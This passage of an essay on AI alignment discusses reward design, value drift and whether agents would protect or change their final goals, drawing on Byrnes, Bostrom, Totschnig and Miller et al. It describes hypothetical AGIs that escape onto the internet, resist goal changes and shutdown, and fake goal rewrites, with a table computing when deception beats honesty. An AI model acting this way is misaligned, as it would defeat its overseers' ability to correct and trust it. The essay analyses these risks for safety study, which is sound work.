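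An AGI in a laboratory might face a similar series of temptations. It breaks a rule in some small way, nobody notices, and it learns that it can gain by breaking rules unnoticed. It then tries something larger, and may eventually copy itself onto the internet to gather resources. Like the robot that hides dropped castings, it learns from a reward that depends only on what happens outside it. Byrnes's reward also depends on his thoughts, so thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him, as immediately as stubbing a toe.

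A brain needs some way to produce that unpleasant signal for beings it has never seen. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem has crude built-in detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch, and that these train a second, learned detector of other people. The learned detector also responds to thoughts. It keeps updating while a person is present. When nobody is there, its learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds.

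Suppose the learned detector responds with 0.8 to the thought of a distant friend in pain, while the built-in detectors respond with 0 because there is no face or voice. If the learned detector corrected a tenth of this mismatch each time, 20 such thoughts would reduce its response to about 0.1. With the updates paused, the response stays at 0.8 and the thought keeps producing discomfort.

*Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes's summary of his ideas, gives a simpler case. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could close their eyes and feel better, and they would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. The brain therefore has to extend the reaction to suspected spiders before it produces the reward, so that suspecting one is unpleasant too. Byrnes adds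 that an agent built this way ends up pursuing a "diffuse soup" of things similar to the original reward, which is one way to keep its desires from fitting that reward too closely.

On this account, learning can change part of an innate signal. The rule that another person's suffering is unpleasant stays fixed, but experience determines what counts as another person's suffering. Byrnes's reconstruction of LeCun's empathy drive also had a learned detector, but the engineers froze it permanently before installing it. The human detector learns again whenever somebody else is present, so it can keep up with changes in how the person thinks about other people. The account is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls it oversimplified.

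One commenter doubted that compassion influences people as much as Byrnes suggests. The commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and that most of the rest behave well in ordinary life because they depend on others and fear getting caught. When states or state-backed companies could escape punishment, as in the colonization of Africa, many did terrible things. Byrnes agreed, but his argument requires only that a reward function can produce human kindness, not that it usually does. This still means that copying the human mechanism would not reliably make an AGI kind.

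### What pausing alone produces

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes stands by what he wrote, but says that in his own thinking he had wrongly come to associate paused updating with kindness. He doesn't press Omega's button because his reward depends on the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. He now thinks that pausing by itself leads to "things like phobias and risk aversion".

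His earlier post explained how a phobia could work. A learned predictor estimates how alarming a situation is, and its estimate can set off the alarm by itself. Suppose the predictor gives a harmless garden spider 0.9 and the body reacts at 0.9. The prediction matches the reaction, so there is no error to learn from. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls such a belief a trapped prior. The foundry robot's avoidance trap is different because the robot never goes near the furnace, whereas a person with a phobia may meet thousands of harmless spiders without losing the fear. Correcting the fear may take carefully designed exposure therapy. Wu made a similar argument about learned fear in the 1994 simulation by Friston and colleagues.

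Risk aversion is no substitute for kindness. A foundry robot with a permanent dislike of getting caught would behave well while the foreman was around, but Byrnes points out that a ruthless agent that is merely afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Pausing updates to a learned reaction preserves it whether it is compassion or a phobia, so the result depends on which reaction the designer pauses.

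### Two dilemmas

The 2026 post restates the whole problem as two dilemmas. In the "visceral reaction updating dilemma," a system trains the AGI's gut reactions by labeling things as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps learning from the labels, new technology will eventually lead it into situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. The foreman's unchecked night shift is a small example. If the AGI stops learning from the labels after a while, its concepts will change until the earlier training no longer means what it did.

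The "value drift dilemma" is whether designers should lock in an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking values in, however, prevents moral growth and makes the AGI brittle when the world changes. Designers who had locked in the common opinions of 1700, for instance, would have locked in acceptance of slavery.

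Byrnes finds all four outcomes intuitively unacceptable. He would reject one approach because of one side of a dilemma, switch to another, and then reject that because of the other side, until he felt there was no solution. He decided this was a mistake, since human society faces both dilemmas too, and would even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he now leans towards continued updating over locking values in.

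Byrnes gives several reasons. People already live this way, and he thinks an AGI could use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. Some of the danger can also be delayed. The AGI he would most like to see is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the risks of more powerful AI and tells people what it finds, and it could start that work before it encountered most of the new technology. He concedes that thinking hard about philosophy could, alone, change its concepts.

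The comparison with people is the weakest of these reasons. People update their desires among others of similar power, who can catch and shame them. In a debate Byrnes imagines in the same post, a pessimist points out that people's behavior goes badly wrong when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power. Byrnes himself concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain set-ups. The appeal to foresight also assumes that the AGI's values are already good when it becomes able to protect them. And continued updating still needs a reward function without dangerous errors, which Byrnes says nobody knows how to write.

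His choice also reflects how bad a situation he assumes. In his scenario, a research group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI, the computing it needs is cheap, other groups will follow within a year or two, and attempts to pause AI development have failed. He says he expects even his favourite plan to fail. Someone who thought there was more time might reasonably reject both sides of each dilemma and look for other options.

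### Replies to the dilemmas

One commenter on *Reward Function Design* tried to make the choice less stark by suggesting that an agent could treat reward as evidence of what is valuable instead of as the valuable thing itself. If the agent knew that this evidence could be misleading, it would have reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible. The foundry robot might then take its first reward for a false report as a sign that something was wrong with the reward, but only if it already had some idea of what the reward was supposed to measure. Another commenter on that post preferred designs in which the agent does maximize its reward, because the reward can include an incentive that keeps the agent willing to be shut down.

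In an exchange under the 2026 post, a commenter proposed making an AGI's exact values matter less by making AIs averse to gambles. Whatever such AIs wanted, they would accept a small, certain payment rather than risk a takeover. Byrnes replied that if people refuse to carry out plans they don't understand, they will turn down some good ones, and the AI will do better by offering plans that merely sound good. If people approve everything, he argued, the AI can take what it wants at no risk. The commenter agreed that this was a flaw but still thought the approach could work.

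In the discussion of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, someone else questioned whether humans are a sound model for the truth-seeking AGI. People who seem to love truth may be after status, at least when they choose what to argue about. This matters for an agent that keeps updating, because a desire for status would reward it for seeming honest. Byrnes answered that people can take pride in things that don't win them status, as when they stand up for a principle though they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He had already conceded in the post that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, so he doubted that designers could stop the updates when an approval-seeking agent had learned honesty but not how to fake it.

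The most direct answer to the value drift dilemma came from a commenter who proposed giving the AI a model of how its own values might change. Before accepting a change, the AI would predict where the whole process would end, and it could refuse a series of small steps because they led to torture. The difficulty is keeping it from also defending every accidental preference it starts with. The commenter thought this would take a decent starting point and some built-in willingness to defer to people's feedback.

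## Whether an agent would choose to change its own final goals

An AI that can forecast a change in its values still has to decide whether to accept it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would usually refuse. He reasons that an agent chooses the action it expects to do most for its current final goals. It will do more for those goals in the future if it still has them, so it usually has a reason to prevent them from changing.

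Suppose the foundry robot can now plan ahead and rewrite its own code, and it judges plans by its present reward rule, +10 for a casting and −1 for each second in the heat. The owner has insulated the battery, and the engineer offers to delete the −1. Without the penalty, the robot would start taking jobs that need 15 seconds beside the furnace for a single casting. By the present rule each of those jobs is worth −5, so the robot turns the offer down, even though it knows that heat can't hurt it any more. The engineer wrote the penalty to protect the battery, but it applies to every second in the heat, whether or not the battery is at risk.

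A robot whose final goal was a working battery would accept the change at once, because it avoids heat only to keep the battery working. Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns.

He also lists situations in which an agent might change a final goal on purpose, judging the change by the goals it already has. Partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so it may adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them verify that it has. Others may care what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. Goals also take up memory. If storing a rule about floods uses 5 units a year, and the rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of saving 2,000 units in a flood, it saves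 an average of only 2 units a year and the agent does better to delete it.

### The argument in a formal model

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the utility function (the rule for scoring outcomes) that it will use from the next step on. They proved that letting the agent choose its utility function is harmless if and only if it foresees the effects of its modifications and scores the future by its current utility function.

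Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface for rewards between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it now averages 0.6 per game and would average 0.1 after using the bug, because it would stop caring about chess. An agent that foresees this drop and scores future games by its current utility function compares 0.6 with 0.1 and leaves the bug alone. An agent that scores each future game by whatever utility function it will have by then compares 0.6 with 1 and uses the bug. An agent that doesn't foresee any effect on its play expects 0.6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the change and could make it by accident.

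Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. Everitt and colleagues treat a Q-learner as following one fixed rule, even though its estimates change. A foundry robot that loses a starting estimate of −1 after eleven trips has therefore kept its final goal. If that goal is reward, the robot has no reason to resist losing the estimate.

The proof assumes that the agent always chooses optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails when rationality is limited, and that such agents can gradually drift away from their designers' aims. This could happen if each version of the agent judges the next change by its own goals, which may already differ from the original ones. If an agent can't detect changes that lose less than 1% of what it currently values, a hundred such changes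 could leave the original goals with about 37% of their influence.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, which means taking the means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent has not yet failed to achieve a goal before abandoning it, and afterwards the goal is no longer the agent's, so failing to achieve it isn't instrumentally irrational.

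A critic in an online discussion of the paper responded with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before the second day. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the paper's account, Marian is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one.

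The critic is right if having a goal means wanting the world to turn out a certain way. Southan means something weaker by a goal, an end that the agent intends to bring about, and claims only that rationality permits giving it up. This disagreement matters less for predicting what an AI will do. Another participant suggested that AIs will probably judge the future by their present values, roughly as people do, and Southan found this plausible. An AI that did so would press the button whether or not rationality required it.

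### Goals that depend on beliefs

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it learns. Totschnig questions two assumptions behind Bostrom's argument: that a rational agent has a well-defined final goal, and that this goal is entirely separate from the agent's beliefs about the world.

Totschnig concedes that two familiar objections to Bostrom's view are inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change the whole direction of their lives, but Bostrom's side can reply that people never had a single definite final goal. The other is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent, but that may be a human standard which an artificial mind need not share.

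Totschnig then argues that beliefs determine what a goal means. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether something shaped like a paperclip is still a paperclip after an AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, to make more. If the AI concludes that it isn't, it won't fill the universe with such objects. A technical definition doesn't fully solve the problem. The metre, for instance, is defined as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so its definition depends on the physics of light. An AI whose goal mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would have to reinterpret the goal or drop it.

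This is a good objection to the claim that a goal can stay perfectly fixed, and the drifting encoder in LeCun's design and Byrnes's example of "flourishing" both support it. But it doesn't show that an agent would choose a new goal. An AI that foresaw its idea of a paperclip shifting toward something it now regards as junk would have the same reason to prevent that shift as any other change of goal. Bostrom allows for an agent that translates its goals into new concepts when its picture of the world changes. If the translation fails, as it would for a goal about phlogiston, the agent loses its goal without wanting to. Totschnig also admits that any estimate of how far meanings will shift is speculative.

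Totschnig's last argument, which he calls incontrovertible, is that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves. He concludes that the AI would treat a goal that serves no value as moot and adopt one it found valid.

The weak step is the assumption that understanding a goal would change how much the agent cares about it. The foundry robot could learn the full history of its heat penalty, including that the penalty no longer serves its purpose, and a second in the heat would still count as −1. People still like sugar after learning that a taste for it suited ancestors who were short of food. And if the AI gives up paperclips because, say, they don't serve beauty, then it already cared more about beauty. Beauty was its real final goal, and Bostrom's argument applies to that goal.

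Totschnig would answer that the AI might discover values it did not start with. He maintains that this would change its goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, which are the four main theories. But Bostrom had already considered moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, and replied that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to be motivated by them. So Totschnig goes too far in calling the fear of a paperclip AI unfounded. An engineer could perhaps build an agent whose judgments about what is worth wanting change what it wants, and people seem to work partly like this, but general intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

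*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the other assumption, objecting that the usual scenarios give an agent one overriding goal that determines all the rest. An agent with many goals could give one up if doing so served the others well enough. Bostrom's argument would then give the agent reason to preserve its overall mix of goals, but not necessarily any single built-in like or dislike.

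### An AI that rewrites its goals so that people believe it

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020, *Philosophies*) discusses the exception about trust. It opens with a story in which programmers build an AGI that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. The AGI raises its own intelligence to about the human level, and the programmers, worried that it may one day turn them into paperclips, ask what it can do to reassure them. It could promise to look after their welfare, but the programmers can work out that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects this to produce more paperclips.

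The story gives no figures, but some simple ones show when the AGI would benefit from the rewrite. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived with its original goal and 400 if it survived with the mixed one. The programmers would leave it running 10% of the time if it only made a promise, and 90% of the time if they believed that it had rewritten itself. It could also fake the rewrite, but they would catch it 70% of the time and switch it off.

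| What the AGI does | Chance that it stays on | Paperclips if it does | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and changes nothing | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Really rewrites its goals | 90% | 400 | 360 |
| Fakes the rewrite | 27% | 1,000 | 270 |

The real rewrite is the best option by the standard of the old goal. The bare promise would be better if the programmers trusted the AGI enough to leave it running more than 36% of the time anyway, and faking the rewrite would be better if they caught fakes less than 60% of the time. At a 30% chance of getting caught, for example, faking is worth 630 paperclips. An honest rewrite is therefore less attractive when the AGI is better at deception, and more attractive when the programmers can read its code. In the story, the AGI also makes its code easier to understand once the programmers worry that it is only pretending.

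Miller and colleagues point out that it wouldn't help the AGI to keep its old goal and just behave as the rewritten version would, since the programmers are responding to the goal itself. They give three conditions that will usually hold when an agent wants to change its utility function: it expects the change to bring better results as judged by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the function. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it wouldn't care how others treat it, so it would leave its goals alone.

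An agent can add a new goal without replacing the old one. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays nicely. Suppose the AGI gains 10 if she plays nicely and loses 4 if it gives her the reward. Once she has played nicely, the AGI does better by withholding the reward. Alice expects this, so she doesn't play nicely and the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI visibly gives itself a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, it ends up with 5 if it cheats and 6 if it keeps its promise. Alice can then trust it, and it gets 6 instead of 0. The penalty is in effect a new innate signal that the AGI has installed in itself.

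Such changes can lead an agent to work against its original goal. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each takes on half of the other's goal. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless both adopt its goals. The extra thumbtacks make this worthwhile under the mixed goal, so the former paperclip maximizer agrees and ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this if, at the first rewrite, it had added a strong dislike of any later change that its original goal would reject. Its partners would trust it less if its earlier self had made the new goals easier to change again, or might have hidden a mechanism for switching itself back.

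Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal in any environment. The cases are weaker evidence against the argument that agents will protect their goals, because the agent rewrites its goal only when the old goal favours doing so. The paper has no experiments, and it is unknown how often real systems would meet its conditions.

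### Avoiding the experiences that would change it

An agent that can't edit its code can still protect its desires by choosing its experiences. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and gives the example that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. Smoking would be rewarding, and the reward would update his desires so that he wanted more cigarettes, a desire he doesn't want to have. To reason like this, an agent needs to understand how its own learning works and have enough foresight to avoid the experience in the first place.

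A foundry robot that understood its own learning could do the same for its honesty. Every undetected false report would earn it a reward and weaken its honesty, so it could check the floor twice before reporting to avoid filing a false report by accident and collecting the reward. Its designers would approve. The robot with a false dislike of the furnace would lose that dislike after eleven trips. But if it wants to avoid the heat as an end in itself, and its rating isn't just a forecast of reward that it would willingly correct, it has the same reason to refuse the first trip. Both robots reason from what they want now, whether or not their designers approve. Byrnes says that the practice can be good or bad from the programmer's point of view but is always good from the AGI's.

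The greedy robot that stayed in the corridor by accident would go to the furnace if it learned that trips give a reward of +0.5, but a robot that avoids the furnace deliberately can know about the reward and still refuse to go. It would also have a motive to switch off the random choices that free an ε-greedy robot after about 440 steps.

Which preference the agent protects depends on when it comes to understand itself. After five trips to the furnace its estimate is about −0.39, so it would protect a dislike, but after fifteen the estimate is about +0.19 and it would protect a liking. Designers who pause an agent's updates can at least choose when to do so. Byrnes adds that an AGI might use more direct methods, such as lowering its own learning rates or building a successor with different learning code. People can't easily do the same, because brain surgery is much harder than editing software.

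### Changes that people welcome

Byrnes expects AGIs to protect their desires by default, especially those about the distant future. He imagines someone who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a disarmament project. This person would refuse a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave them blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project would suffer.

He calls this a very strong default but warns against treating it as inevitable. An AGI with desires about the future may also have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some changes to its goals. He points to people as proof that this can happen. They fear brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, yet many people are glad of how their desires have changed over the decades and call it growing wiser.

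Being glad of a change afterwards is weak evidence, because the person who approves of it already has the new values. Byrnes himself mentions the cynical reading that people are rationalizing something they had no choice about. Bostrom's example of deciding to have a child is stronger, because some people who don't much like children choose parenthood expecting to come to love the child for its own sake, and so accept the new value in advance. Even this choice may serve an older goal, such as wanting to be the kind of person who cares for someone in this way.

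In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes traces the feeling that it is normal and good for one's values to change to a human social drive that he calls Approval Reward. If he is right, an AGI without such a drive might not share the feeling.

Designers can also build an agent that continually changes its goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes one that chooses its own goals, preferring those that it expects to go better than its current estimates predict. If reaching the end of a maze has a true value of 0.8 and the agent estimates it at 0.3, the goal scores 0.5. Once the agent has learned the maze, the estimate is 0.8, the score is 0, and the agent chooses another goal. It can't keep its scores high by declaring every situation rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match and every score would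 fall to zero. The rule that picks the goals stays the same, and Bostrom's argument suggests that an agent able to rewrite that rule would usually leave it alone.
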